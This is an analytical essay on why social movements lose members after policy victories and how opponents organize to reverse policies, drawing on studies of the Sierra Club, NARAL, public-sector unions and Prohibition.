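The simplest reason is that supporters think the work is done. A new law, a favorable ruling or even smaller signs of progress can create this impression. If this is why they stand down, recruitment and renewals should fall, and supporters should describe the problem as solved in surveys. In 1994 Jack Murray of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental law group, suspected that people who recycled felt they were already doing their part. Polls found that fewer than 5 percent of Americans considered the environment a pressing national problem, although most still called themselves environmentalists.

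People can keep their beliefs and still want less new action. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, turned this idea into a model. A heater stops when the room reaches the chosen temperature, although nobody has touched the dial. In the same way,

demand for more policy = preferred policy − existing policy.

If preferred policy stays the same, anything the government adds reduces the demand for more.

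Suppose a country has five equal-sized groups of voters, who want factories to cut a pollutant by 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent respectively. The existing rules require a 30 percent cut. The table shows whether each group wants stricter or looser rules now, and what it would want after a moderate or a strict new law.

| Cut the group prefers | Old rules (30%) | Moderate law (50%) | Strict law (70%) |
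|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Looser | Looser | Looser |
| 40% | Stricter | Looser | Looser |
| 60% | Stricter | Stricter | Looser |
| 80% | Stricter | Stricter | Stricter |
| 100% | Stricter | Stricter | Stricter |
| Share wanting stricter rules | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Average preferred cut minus required cut | +30 | +10 | −10 |

Support for further action falls from 80 percent to 60 or 40 percent, although nobody's preference has changed. A campaigner who saw only these polls might wrongly think the public had turned against the cause. Even under the strict law, most voters would oppose going back to the old rules. If people choose whichever option is closer to what they want, the three groups that prefer cuts of 60 percent or more would all keep the law. If the government repealed it, 80 percent would want stricter rules again.

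Wlezien tested the model by comparing congressional appropriations from 1977 to 1991 with annual surveys that asked Americans whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. He measured net support for more spending as the percentage who said "too little" minus the percentage who said "too much". After he controlled for changes in hostility toward the Soviet Union, each 1 percent increase in the defense budget was associated with a 2.7-point drop in net support. The result held when he dropped the two years with the largest increases, though it is based on only 15 annual observations.

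The public responded much less to social spending. A 1 percent increase across five areas (cities, education, the environment, health and welfare) was associated with a fall of only 0.18 points. Wlezien found no clear response to the environmental budget alone. He suggests that people hear a lot about the defense budget but little about individual social programs. If so, the model should fit a famous victory better than the details of its later implementation.

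Preferences can also change while policy does. In *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending*, Wlezien and Soroka (2019) note that American welfare spending has risen over time while demand for more has stayed fairly flat, which under the thermostatic model implies that the amount people wanted rose too. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues think the model suits partisan issues, but that opinion on cultural change follows long trends in social values. On cultural issues, demand may therefore keep growing after a victory.

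### Less danger, more free-riding

People who support a policy may not pay to defend it. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that people will rarely contribute to a shared benefit they would receive anyway (summarized in Walker 1983). Suppose a clean air law is worth $1,000 to a supporter, and her $40 membership fee raises its chance of survival by one in a million. Her expected return on the fee is a tenth of a cent. If she considers only her own interest, she will free-ride, enjoying the benefit while others pay for it.

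This arithmetic explains why most supporters never join, but it doesn't explain why members leave after a victory, since the fee was a bad bargain all along. Members must have had other motives, such as anger, a sense of duty or an exaggerated idea of their own influence. A friendly election or a reassuring ruling can weaken those motives and make free-riding more tempting. If this explanation is right, membership should rise and fall with the level of danger even when the policy stays the same.

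Hansen (1985), in *The Political Economy of Group Membership*, modeled people as responding to shared political benefits mainly in threatening times, which fits the general tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. Membership figures for the Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters and the Home Builders supported the prediction. Because Hansen used totals for whole organizations, the study can't show whether the people who joined under threat were the ones who left when the threat ended.

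*Growing the Green Giant* (Coley and Schachle 2021) provides a longer test with an environmental group, using the Sierra Club's annual membership figures from 1960 to 2016. Some of the largest changes in membership came when the presidency changed parties.

| Period | President | Change in Sierra Club members |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 1981 | Ronald Reagan (Republican) takes office | Almost +65,000 |
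| 1981 to 1982 | Reagan | About +80,000 |
| 1990 to 2000 | George H. W. Bush (Republican), then Clinton (Democrat) from 1993 | +12,147 |
| 2000 to 2001 | George W. Bush (Republican) takes office | More than +90,000 |
| 2008 to 2009 | Barack Obama (Democrat) takes office | Almost −60,000 |

In a statistical analysis of the whole period, membership grew faster under Republican presidents, who were usually less friendly to environmental regulation. Control of Congress made no clear difference. The main weakness of the analysis is that the presidency changed parties only seven times, so one or two unusual presidents could account for much of the result. The 2009 fall in membership also came during a severe recession, although unemployment did not predict membership in the analysis.

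James Watt, Reagan's first interior secretary, was so hostile to conservation that membership of many environmental groups rose by as much as 90 percent, according to The Nation's *Environmentalism Turns 16*. After Watt left in 1983, the groups had difficulty keeping their new members, even though Reagan was still president. People apparently responded to a recognizable enemy as well as to the government's policies.

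The slump of the early 1990s is weaker evidence than it appears. High Country News' *Some groups hot some not* reports that the Wilderness Society shrank from 404,000 members in 1990 to 300,000 in 1993. UC Santa Barbara's *Lecture Notes on Environmental Issues* puts its membership at 350,000 in 1991. If the two sources counted members in the same way, about half the loss came under a Republican president, well before Clinton's election. The Sierra Club's director blamed the economy and pointed out that charitable giving was down nationwide, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nation's Green Advocates See Their Groups on Critical List*. But the recession can't fully explain the slump either, because the Environmental Defense Fund, which favored market-based solutions, grew from 100,000 members to about 250,000 between 1990 and 1994. Clinton's election probably prolonged a decline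 that had already begun.

Landmark laws did not affect the Sierra Club the way friendly presidents did. President Richard Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act at the start of 1970, and Congress passed major laws on air, water and endangered species over the next few years. The club still grew from 114,336 members in 1970 to 181,773 in 1980. The first Earth Day had stirred public interest, and the club still had ski resorts and pipelines to fight.

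### Attention moves elsewhere

After a victory, journalists usually move on to another story, and the winning group may lose the donors and recruits that their coverage brought in. The Sierra Club's first campaign, soon after its founding in 1892, opposed a bill to shrink Yosemite National Park. After Congress voted the bill down twice, the club disappeared from the newspapers and its membership fell. Its leaders responded with a regular bulletin and annual trips to the mountains, which gave members a reason to stay between campaigns. Coley and Schachle take this account from histories of the club, which kept no annual membership figures at the time.

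Polls can help distinguish satisfied supporters from distracted ones. People who think a problem has been solved should worry less about that problem in particular, while people distracted by a larger event should worry less about unrelated problems too. Bosso and Guber, in *Maintaining Presence*, describe a clear case of distraction after the September 11 attacks. Between 2001 and 2004, concern about the environment fell by 15 points in Gallup polls, and Americans became less worried about hunger, crime, drugs and race relations as well.

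The Sierra Club's membership reached a record in 2004 as a committed minority joined to fight George W. Bush, even though the wider public had lost interest. Opinion polls are therefore a poor measure of whether a movement's members are leaving.

Donors are harder to follow, because when one group's income falls, people may have stopped giving or may now give to something else. Following the same donors across several causes would show which. In 1994, groups that had lost members turned to foundations, wealthy donors and marketing schemes. The Audubon Society offered free membership to anyone who bought a teddy bear named Nature Bear, which probably increased its membership more than its influence in Congress.

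### Government posts and internal quarrels

When a friendly government takes office, it often hires people from the movement that supported it. The movement loses experienced leaders, and those who remain may hesitate to criticize former colleagues. A researcher could count these departures, then check whether the groups that lost the most people became less likely to sue or criticize the government.

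The evidence on this cause is thin. Bosso and Guber write that under Clinton, environmentalists knew "the top layers of the bureaucracy were in friendly hands" and that he would block most hostile bills. That access may have been worth losing a few leaders while it lasted. Under George W. Bush, environmental groups had even less access than under Reagan.

Victory can also divide a coalition by removing the goal its members shared, as *Dobbs* did to the antiabortion movement. Joint campaigns should then become rarer, while resignations and rival proposals become more common. In 1994 the Sierra Club was losing both moderate and more radical members. A former head of its Montana chapter resigned because he considered a bill to protect 35 million acres too extreme. Two other former members founded a group that wanted to end all commercial logging in the ancient forests of the Northwest. The club's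 director, Carl Pope, said, "All too often lately, we seem to be treating each other like the enemy." Officials threatened to cut off computer access for members who used email to insult each other.

Quarrels don't necessarily make an organization shrink. In the 1960s many Sierra Club members accused the club's directors of serving corporate interests by endorsing a site for a nuclear power plant, yet membership grew sevenfold over the decade. The lull may have partly caused the infighting of 1994, since members with no common enemy had more time to argue.

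Psychological research suggests how a split between moderates and radicals could become permanent. Becker and Tausch's *A dynamic model of engagement in normative and non-normative collective action* describes a study of German students who took part in radical protests, such as blocking highways. The more they did so, the less they later identified with students in general. In a follow-up experiment, students who imagined taking radical action distanced themselves from other students only when they were told that most students did not support it. If a victory satisfies the moderates, radicals who want to continue may likewise find that most of their movement does not support them.

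### Success can also build confidence

Winning can also help a movement mobilize. People learn from a victory that protest works, and those who believe this are more likely to protest. The sociologist Doug McAdam showed in 1982 that sympathetic presidents and Supreme Court justices encouraged the civil rights movement to mobilize in the 1950s and 1960s. Coley and Schachle suggest that signs of opportunity motivate people who lack rights or resources, while threats motivate people who already have something to lose. A landmark victory can give such a disadvantaged group something to lose, so signs of opportunity may no longer bring in members as they once did.

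The most direct evidence comes from *Emotional reactions to success and failure of collective action* (Tausch and Becker, 2013). The researchers surveyed students in January 2008, during student protests against university tuition fees that the German state of Hesse had introduced. Afterward a new state government abolished the fees, but a court ruled that they were constitutional, so a later government could bring them back. Of the 189 students who had agreed to a second survey, 98 completed it.

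Students who felt prouder of the abolition had more confidence in their movement, and more confident students were more willing to protest again. Anger about the court ruling directly increased students' willingness to protest. Both results held after the researchers accounted for each student's earlier answers.

This is good evidence that pride in a victory can keep people involved. It does not show that the average student became more active after winning, because the study compared students with one another. Willingness to protest could have fallen overall while remaining highest among the proudest students. The survey also measured what students intended to do, which is often more than they end up doing. All the students had experienced a defeat as well as the victory, so the study can't show how they would have felt if the fees had seemed permanently gone.

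An experiment in the same dispute suggests that anger, more than feeling good about taking part, makes people willing to protest again. In *Emotional Consequences of Collective Action Participation*, Becker, Tausch and Wagner randomly assigned 101 students to five groups. One group read out a hostile message to the state government and blew a whistle while researchers recorded them. These students felt better about themselves and angrier at the government, but only the anger accounted for their greater willingness to protest in the future, according to Becker and Tausch's review. The researchers asked, among other things, whether the students would demonstrate if the government planned to reintroduce fees. Winners who have stopped protesting may still be ready to return if the government plans to reverse their victory, and membership figures would not count them.

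The most committed activists' involvement may depend less on results. Blackwood and Louis (2012), in *If it matters for the group then it matters to me*, followed activists who protested against the Iraq war and failed to get the troops withdrawn. Those who identified most strongly as activists gave less weight to influencing government decisions when judging the movement's success. The study concerns a defeat, so it is only indirect evidence about victories. But if committed activists also stay after a win, most of the people who leave will be newer or less attached members. The movement would then lose money and crowds but keep its experienced organizers.

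### When standing down does harm

Supporters can safely stand down if they can tell when the policy is in danger and return in time. A repeal bill gives them a good chance, because it usually takes months to pass and attracts news coverage. Smaller changes often get very little coverage. In April 2001, only 28 percent of Americans in a Pew poll knew that George W. Bush had decided against limiting carbon dioxide from power plants, and 20 percent knew he had delayed tighter standards for arsenic in drinking water. Wlezien's results suggest the same problem with budgets. A large cut in defense spending would probably increase public demand for defense spending, but a cut in environmental spending might go unnoticed.

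Standing down is riskier when a policy needs continuing work. After Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990, Michael Fischer, then the Sierra Club's director, said the next step was putting it into effect in the states, where opponents were also organizing. Some laws need new enforcement money every year, as national Prohibition did after the Anti-Saloon League won it. Supporters who stand down after winning such a law rely on officials and legislators to keep choosing to enforce it.

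The environmental movement's slump in the 1990s seems to have done more to prevent new laws than to weaken old ones. By late September 1994, Congress had passed no major environmental legislation that year, and opponents had blocked bills to strengthen protections for drinking water and endangered species. In October, Congress passed a law protecting large areas of the California desert. Republicans took control of Congress the following year, but Clinton fought off most of their attempts to weaken existing laws. A less friendly president might have signed their bills while the movement was still short of members and money.

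Supporters also need a working organization to return to. Fahrenthold and Brown (2025) report in *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart* that the club made $3.6 million in federal political donations during the 2020 campaign against Donald Trump and none in 2024. When Trump began rolling back pollution limits in 2025, the club was in an internal conflict that ended with its board firing the executive director. His successor replied in *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage* that the article dredged up old stories and that the club had already been addressing the problems. Even so, the return of a hostile president did not bring the club a revival like those of 1981 and 2001.

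## Why losers organize

The Sierra Club's failure to revive in 2025 suggests that a hostile government isn't enough to make people organize. They also have to notice the threat, have the means to respond and find allies who can help them win. Many people who lose from a policy don't meet all three conditions, and politicians sometimes write laws to keep them from doing so.

### What a countermovement needs

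A countermovement organizes to keep the status quo or to undo another movement's recent gains. In a 1996 article summarized in *Strange Bedfellows* (Dorf and Tarrow 2014), the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg set out three conditions for a countermovement to emerge. The original movement must show signs of success, some part of the population must see that success as a threat, and the opposition must have influential allies.

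The campaign against abortion reform met all three conditions before *Roe*, and the Catholic bishops were its influential allies. The conditions also imply that a movement with no chance of winning shouldn't attract organized opponents, because nobody has a reason to spend money to stop it.

Meyer and Staggenborg argued that opposing movements become part of each other's political environment, so each has to adapt to what the other does. Between 1974 and 2009, religious conservatives put 146 measures against gay rights on state and local ballots, according to research by Amy Stone that Dorf and Tarrow cite. Gay rights groups had to divert money and staff to these votes, and in the process learned to run professional election campaigns.

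Patashnik has a similar theory about government policies. In an interview for Trending Globally's *How backlash came to define American politics* (2024), he said that a backlash needs motives, means and political opportunities. His book *Countermobilization* traces the motives to policies that impose losses, go further than voters want or challenge arrangements people are strongly attached to. People may also object when a policy helps a group they consider undeserving, even if they lose nothing themselves.

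The Affordable Care Act created many of these motives. It required Americans to have health insurance or pay a tax penalty, taxed medical devices and expensive insurance plans, and set standards that led insurers to cancel some existing plans. It also reduced Medicare payments to doctors and hospitals. Although the law didn't cut Medicare benefits, many people feared that it would damage the program. Doctors, hospitals and older Americans already had organizations that could respond, and they could ally with the Republican Party, which opposed the entire law.

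The theory is easier to apply after a backlash than before one. Almost every major law imposes a loss on somebody, and the American system gives opponents many places to challenge it, so an analyst who knows that a backlash occurred can usually find opponents' motives and opportunities. A harder test would be to predict the reaction to a law from its text and a list of the organizations it affects, before anyone has responded. Patashnik's cases without a backlash are useful because they show where the theory might have wrongly predicted one.

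### Who pays

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that the distribution of a policy's costs and benefits shapes the conflict over it. When the costs are concentrated and the benefits diffuse, the people who pay have a strong reason to organize and the people who benefit have almost none. Suppose a safety rule costs each of 20 companies $5 million a year and saves each of 100 million consumers $2 a year. The rule is worth having, since it saves $200 million a year and costs $100 million. But a company would break even on $500,000 of lobbying within a year if the money raised the chance of repeal by ten percentage points. Each consumer would lose only $2 a year from repeal, so few would spend an afternoon defending the rule.

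Wilson thought such rules pass mainly when a skilled advocate stirs up the public, often after a scandal or a disaster. The period after the victory is dangerous because the public's attention fades while the companies go on paying every year.

Two Democratic climate policies faced many of the same opponents but used different methods. Under President Obama, Democrats proposed a cap-and-trade system, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Economists liked its efficiency, but the oil industry and conservative Tea Party groups fought it, and many people feared higher electricity bills. In 2022, Democrats instead passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidized clean energy. Patashnik pointed out on Trending Globally in January 2024 that the subsidies had provoked no comparable reaction, although the parties were still polarized and the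 opposing groups still had plenty of money.

That supports his emphasis on imposed losses, though the economy was also much weaker in 2010 than in 2022. A policy that avoids a backlash still faces other dangers, such as a new majority looking for money to pay for tax cuts. In July 2025 a Republican Congress ended or shortened many of the clean energy subsidies, even though there had been no popular revolt against clean energy.

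Concentrated costs also can't explain every backlash. According to Patashnik, the Wall Street bailouts of the Great Recession provoked a backlash, but the government's rescue of savings and loan associations, a type of mortgage lender, did not. Both rescues spread their costs across taxpayers. The reactions may have differed because people resented the Wall Street banks more.

Sometimes the people who organize have lost nothing material. In North Carolina, conservatives mobilized against legislation protecting transgender people from discrimination. SoRelle argues that they lost no money or benefits but felt that they had lost status. If so, compensation would be hard to design, since a government can repay a company for a lost market more easily than it can restore someone's sense of status.

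### Parties and existing organizations

Backlashes are rarely completely spontaneous or manufactured, according to Patashnik. Political parties can turn scattered complaints into a long campaign because they already have staff, donors and candidates. Attacking the other party's main achievement also rallies a party's own supporters and distracts them from internal disputes.

A party can benefit from mobilizing against a policy even if it never reverses it. Republicans gained more than 60 seats in the House of Representatives in 2010, and Patashnik thinks the reaction against the Affordable Care Act helped them considerably. They never managed to repeal the law. A party that expects to win seats has reason to keep fighting long after an interest group would have given up.

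Most of the backlashes in Patashnik's newspaper archive came from conservatives. He argues that most major policy changes expand what the government does, so the people who object are usually on the right. When conservatives change the status quo, liberals react the same way, as they did after *Dobbs*.

Opponents without suitable organizations may take decades to build them. In the late 1950s, American states began giving public employees the right to bargain collectively, and teachers' unions became powerful in state politics. One conservative activist recalled that the unions would promote the same bill in several states at once, while local conservatives were "on their own in each state." *Policy Feedback as Political Weapon* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2018) describes how conservatives responded. In 1973, conservative politicians founded the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which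 writes model bills for state legislators to copy. A network of state think tanks followed in 1986, and Americans for Prosperity, which combines paid staff with grassroots volunteers, followed in 2004.

ALEC also wanted lower taxes and lighter regulation, so the unions' success was only one reason for founding it. The best-known defeat of the public unions came in Wisconsin in 2011, almost forty years after ALEC began. Someone who studied only the first decade of union gains would have found little organized opposition and might have concluded that the losers had accepted those gains.

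### Organizing against a victory nobody has won

Conservatives began fighting same-sex marriage before the main gay rights groups had made it a priority. In 1991 three couples sued the state of Hawaii for the right to marry, and in 1993 the state's highest court let their case continue. The large gay rights groups had not organized the lawsuit. They had other problems to deal with and feared asking for more than the public would accept.

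Social conservatives took the case more seriously. The Constitution requires states to give "full faith and credit" to each other's legal acts, so they worried that a couple could marry in Hawaii and demand recognition at home. In 1996 Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act, which limited marriage to a man and a woman for federal purposes. Fifteen states passed similar laws in 1995 and 1996. No state recognized same-sex marriage until a Massachusetts court ruled in favor of it in 2003.

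Dorf and Tarrow argue that this anticipatory countermobilization pushed the gay rights movement into a fight it had been avoiding. In 2012 they interviewed ten of the movement's leaders, all lawyers by training, and asked why marriage had become a priority. Three leaders named the conservative campaign without prompting, and five more agreed once the researchers suggested it. The other two doubted that it had been a major factor. One of the leaders who agreed said that "it's easier to get people to push back against something awful" than to get them to invest in seeking a new right.

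Ten interviews about events up to two decades earlier can't settle the question, especially when half of the leaders agreed with the theory only after hearing it. But the leaders had little reason to invent this account, because it portrays them as following their opponents and their own supporters. Couples who wanted to marry had been calling the legal groups for years, and some became angry when lawyers told them nothing could be done. Half of the leaders also said the Hawaii and Vermont lawsuits had shown them that courts might agree. The movement would probably have taken up marriage eventually, and the conservative campaign made it do so sooner.

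The case fits Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions better than it first appears to. The Hawaii ruling was a sign of success, even though three couples had won it without help from the major groups. Conservatives then won their own landmark victory, the Defense of Marriage Act, and the people who lost organized. In 2004 San Francisco issued marriage licenses to same-sex couples, but the courts later annulled the marriages. When the sociologist Verta Taylor and her colleagues surveyed participants, nearly half said they had since shifted their activism from other causes to marriage.

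An early campaign can also make the other side retreat. Dorf and Tarrow note that American labor leaders often renounced radical aims after the Second World War because anticommunism was so strong. Some supporters of the Equal Rights Amendment disowned the idea of drafting women after opponents used it against the amendment. Organizing in advance, as AI investors have done through super PACs, may therefore weaken a movement or give it a clearer enemy. Dorf and Tarrow raise both possibilities but don't explain how to predict which will happen.

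### A contest with unequal stakes

Loss aversion is a common explanation for why losers fight harder than winners. In experiments with small gambles, people typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. A simple model shows what would follow if they weighed policies the same way.

Suppose a new policy is worth *V* to the winners and takes the same amount from the losers, who feel the loss as 2*V*. The winners spend *W* on defending the policy and the losers spend *L* on reversing it. Each side's chance of prevailing is its share of total spending, so the losers' chance is *L*/(*W* + *L*). Each side wants to maximize its stake multiplied by its chance of prevailing, minus what it spends.

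A side should keep spending until another dollar buys only a dollar's worth of improvement in its prospects. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own effort, this gives:

- for the winners, *V* × *L*/(*W* + *L*)² = 1
- for the losers, 2*V* × *W*/(*W* + *L*)² = 1

Since both expressions equal 1, *V* × *L* = 2*V* × *W*, so *L* = 2*W*. The losers spend twice as much as the winners and prevail with probability 2/3. Substituting *L* = 2*W* into either equation gives *W* = 2*V*/9 and *L* = 4*V*/9.

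If *V* is $9 million, the winners spend $2 million and the losers spend $4 million. Spending a third million would raise the winners' chance of keeping the policy from 33 to 43 percent. That increase is worth about $860,000 to them, less than the $1 million it would cost. The winners are therefore spending as much as their stake justifies, even though they look complacent.

The argument assumes that reference points stay fixed, but they move. Once the winners come to see the new policy as normal, they would experience its reversal as a loss, so their stake doubles too. Both sides then spend the same amount, and each side's chance of winning returns to 1/2. The losers may also adapt eventually. If they come to see restoring the old policy as a gain rather than the recovery of a loss, their stake falls to *V* and the advantage passes to the winners.

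| Who sees the new policy as normal | Winners' stake | Losers' stake | Winners spend | Losers spend | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | $9 million | $18 million | $2 million | $4 million | 2/3 |
| Winners only | $18 million | $18 million | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | 1/2 |
| Both sides | $18 million | $9 million | $4 million | $2 million | 1/3 |

Loss aversion therefore helps the losers most in the first years after a policy passes, but later it may protect the policy. Republican attempts to repeal the Affordable Care Act provoked a backlash of their own, according to Trending Globally, as loss aversion would predict once people rely on a new benefit. But the antiabortion movement kept fighting for almost fifty years, so some losers evidently don't adapt. People who regard a policy as morally wrong may never accept it as normal.

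The probabilities aren't forecasts. The model treats each side as a single decision-maker, so it ignores free-riding, and it assumes that both sides can afford whatever they want to spend. It also assumes that reversing a policy is as easy as keeping it. In practice, American opponents of a law must usually get a repeal through both houses of Congress and past the president, while its supporters can usually block repeal by holding the House, the Senate or the presidency.

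### Does threat make people act?

The evidence that people work harder to prevent a loss than to secure a gain is weaker for politics than for gambling. *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism* (Miller and Krosnick, 2004) describes a test of the idea in the late 1990s, using fundraising letters for the Ohio branch of NARAL. The sample was 9,000 registered Democratic women who did not already belong to the group and lived in the six postal areas of one county where it had the most members.

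Each woman was randomly assigned one of three letters. The basic letter described the group's work and the obstacles to abortion in Ohio. The threat letter added that powerful members of Congress were trying to restrict abortion further, and the opportunity letter added that powerful members were trying to remove existing restrictions. All three letters asked for a donation and enclosed a postcard to President Clinton that the woman could sign and send back. The post office returned 1,322 letters undelivered.

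| Letter | Women who donated | Women who signed the postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 (0.23%) | 28 (1.08%) |
| Threat | 11 (0.43%) | 23 (0.91%) |
| Opportunity | 10 (0.39%) | 39 (1.52%) |

Miller and Krosnick concluded that threat increased donations while opportunity did not. The numbers hardly support that distinction, because the threat letter produced just one more donor than the opportunity letter. Even the threat letter's advantage over the basic letter was significant only by a lenient statistical test. The postcard results favored opportunity, which brought in more signatures than threat did.

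The researchers suggest that people choose the action they think will work. Someone who fears a hostile bill may pay a lobbying group to fight it, while someone who hears of a promising bill may send encouragement to a friendly president. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They also propose "threat fatigue" as a possible explanation. These women had probably received many alarming letters, and repeated warnings can make an organization look ineffective or manipulative. Threats might then be better at recruiting new members than keeping old ones, which would fit NARAL's rapid growth in 1989 and its slump a few years later.

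Later experiments with real political behavior found no general advantage for negative messages. *New evidence suggests that going negative does not motivate political action* (Mann, 2019) describes four experiments that Mann ran with Kevin Arceneaux and David Nickerson. In one, callers urged registered voters in four states to vote. In the other three, callers asked to transfer people to their governor's office about an environmental policy. Some people heard what they would gain from the right outcome, and others heard what they would lose from the wrong one. The negative message worked better in only one experiment, and its advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated that experiment three months later with the same scripts.

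These experiments test the effect of a threat's wording more than the effect of the threat itself. In the script that Mann reproduces, callers told everyone that the governor wanted to overturn a rule on carbon pollution, then said either that keeping the rule would create jobs or that losing it would destroy jobs. Both groups knew the policy was in danger, so the results don't contradict the Sierra Club's surges under hostile presidents. But they suggest that loss aversion contributes less to such surges than the news coverage, deadlines and recognizable enemies that come with a real threat.

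In the contest model, if the losers' stake is *k* times the winners', their chance of prevailing is *k*/(1 + *k*). That chance is 67 percent if a loss weighs twice as much as a gain, but 55 percent if it weighs only 1.2 times as much. In the second case, loss aversion would make little difference, and most of the losers' advantage would have to come from concentrated costs or better organization.

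### Threats that nobody notices

Miller and Krosnick define a policy threat as the belief that powerful people are working to change a policy in an unwanted direction. By this definition, a real danger can mobilize only people who believe it exists, and a mistaken fear can also mobilize people, as the rumors about Medicare did. In the contest model, if only half of the losers notice their loss, their combined stake falls from 2*V* to *V*, which gives the two sides equal odds before the winners have adapted.

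Unnoticed losses may also explain why Patashnik found little backlash when governments extended welfare benefits to people with felony drug convictions. Many voters would consider this group undeserving, which should have given them a motive to object. But few voters probably heard about the change, and no organization had much to gain from telling them. Voters rely heavily on interest groups and party politicians to spot threats, so a policy that these groups and politicians overlook can survive with very little public support.

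In November 1994, California voters approved Proposition 187, a highly publicized ballot measure to bar unauthorized immigrants from public schools, most public health care and other services. Courts blocked most of it, but the campaign had alarmed many Latinos, including citizens and legal residents. Over the next few years, large numbers of Latino immigrants became citizens and registered to vote.

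The best-known study of the aftermath of Proposition 187 is *Citizens by Choice, Voters by Necessity* (2001), by Adrian Pantoja, Ricardo Ramírez and Gary Segura. It compared Latino turnout in the 1996 election in California, Texas and Florida, and found especially high turnout among immigrants who had recently become citizens in California. The comparison helps rule out a national trend, which would have affected all three states. It is less clear how much of the difference came from people changing their behavior, because immigrants who sought citizenship in response to Proposition 187 may already have been unusually interested in politics. Many others had gained legal status under a 1986 amnesty and were becoming eligible for citizenship at about that time, so naturalizations would have risen anyway.

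Latino organizations and unions also ran citizenship and registration drives, which gave frightened people a way to respond. That help may have been essential. Researchers generally think restrictive immigration policies are the main reason Latinos become politically active, but Cruz Nichols questions whether threatening messages are enough to make them act. A threat can immobilize people by making them feel less able to respond.

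### Losers who cannot fight back

In August 1981 PATCO, the federal air traffic controllers' union, went on strike, although the law forbade federal employees to strike. President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of the controllers and banned the government from rehiring them. The strike and the union collapsed suddenly, as The Nation's *Winging It* recounts. Capital & Main describes the firings as the start of three decades of attacks on collective bargaining.

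Patashnik discusses the fired air traffic controllers in "Where's the Backlash?", a chapter of *Countermobilization*. They had a very strong motive to fight back because they had lost their careers, and the losses were highly concentrated. But the firings also stripped the union of its members, its income and its power to disrupt air travel. A smaller penalty, such as a pay cut, might have led to a longer fight because it would have left the union intact.

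The contest model can fit this case if we limit how much the losers can spend. Suppose they would like to spend $4 million but can raise only $500,000. The winners' best response is to spend about $1.6 million, less than before, and the chance of reversal drops from 67 to 24 percent. The winners can safely spend less because the losers lack money, even though the losers care about the outcome as much as ever.

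Some politicians deliberately use laws to weaken opposing groups, a strategy Hertel-Fernandez calls using policy feedback as a political weapon. A law can make it harder for a group to attract and keep members, discourage its supporters from participating in politics, or weaken the government agencies that serve them. He studied eight states that passed laws based on ALEC's model bills about public employees' unions. Some of the laws stopped employers from automatically deducting union dues from paychecks, which meant workers had to take an extra step to pay. Wisconsin's law limited what unions could bargain over, so workers had less reason to join.

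After these laws passed, the share of public employees who belonged to a union fell by about five percentage points, or roughly 15 percent of the average level. The income of the main teachers' union fell by about 17 percent of its average. Public employees also became less politically active, according to national surveys about activities such as donating to campaigns and attending rallies. This drop in activity matters most for the wider pattern because public employees tend to be more educated and more interested in politics than other workers, so they might have been expected to stay active without a union's encouragement.

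Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that something else could have caused both the laws and the decline, since legislatures didn't choose their policies at random. But the laws probably caused much of the decline, because union membership had been stable in the years before they passed, and the results held after he accounted for unemployment and for which party controlled the state.

Wisconsin's law did provoke a reaction at first. *The Political Consequences of Controversial Education Reform* (Biasi and Sandholtz, 2025) notes the mass protests of 2011, and opponents forced Governor Scott Walker into a recall election in 2012, which he won. The law took effect at different times in different school districts, so the paper compares districts where it already applied with those where it didn't yet. The law reduced the unions' income and their donations to Walker's opponent. It also raised his vote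 share by about a fifth of his winning margin, with larger gains where the unions had been stronger.

Part of Walker's gain may have come from voters who liked the law's results, since test scores rose and some teachers earned more. Biasi and Sandholtz found that he gained more where more voters benefited from the reform. The Wisconsin law may therefore have helped him both by weakening its opponents and by winning over some of the public.

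This kind of law works best against organizations whose income depends on legal arrangements, as unions' income depends on payroll deductions. It would do less to a company with several profitable products, because restricting one product gives the company a reason to fight and leaves it revenue from the others to pay for the campaign.

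## How organized losers undo a policy

Losers who stay organized still need someone with the power to change the policy, such as a legislature, a court or the voters. They can seek repeal or gradual erosion. Serious campaigns usually try several routes at once, because nobody knows which will work.

### Routes from organization to result

The times below are rough and apply to the United States.

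| Route | What opponents need most | Typical time | How visible it is to the winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal repeal | A legislative majority, or far more for a constitutional amendment | One election to several decades | Very |
| Narrowing laws | Friendly legislators and skilled drafters | Months for each law, decades for the full effect | Moderately for each law, poorly for the total |
| Starved budgets | Allies on spending committees | One budget year | Low until services close |
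| Weak enforcement | Officials who would rather not enforce | Weeks or months | Low |
| Litigation | A plaintiff, lawyers and receptive judges | Two to ten years | Low until a major ruling |
| Appointments | Influence over a president or governor, and vacancies | Years to decades | High for top courts, low for agencies |
| Ballot measures | Signatures, advertising money and a majority | One to two years | Very |
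| Another level of government | Allies in a state capital or in Congress | Months to years | Low if the winners watch only one level |

Opponents often narrow a policy by changing a legal definition. The constitutional amendment that created national Prohibition banned "intoxicating liquors", and an ordinary statute, the Volstead Act, defined these as drinks with more than 0.5 percent alcohol. In 1933, while the amendment was still in force, Congress legalized weak beer by raising the limit to 3.2 percent.

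Budgets and enforcement are easy targets because they depend on continuing cooperation. New York repealed its Prohibition enforcement law in 1923, and Montana did the same in 1926, as Kyvig (1979) recounts in *Repealing National Prohibition*. Alcohol remained illegal in both states, but federal agents had to do more of the enforcement.

A lawsuit can cost little compared with what it might achieve. In 1930 a federal judge ruled that the states had ratified the Prohibition amendment by the wrong procedure. The ruling would have voided the entire amendment, but the Supreme Court reversed it the next year.

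Appointments depend on other tactics to change policy, since a new judge needs a case to decide, but one appointment can affect policy for decades. The antiabortion movement combined appointments with litigation and laws restricting abortion. Losers can also move the fight to another level of government. Opponents of a national law can look for friendlier states, while an industry that keeps losing in the states may ask Congress for a weaker national law that overrides state laws.

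### The Anti-Saloon League after its victory

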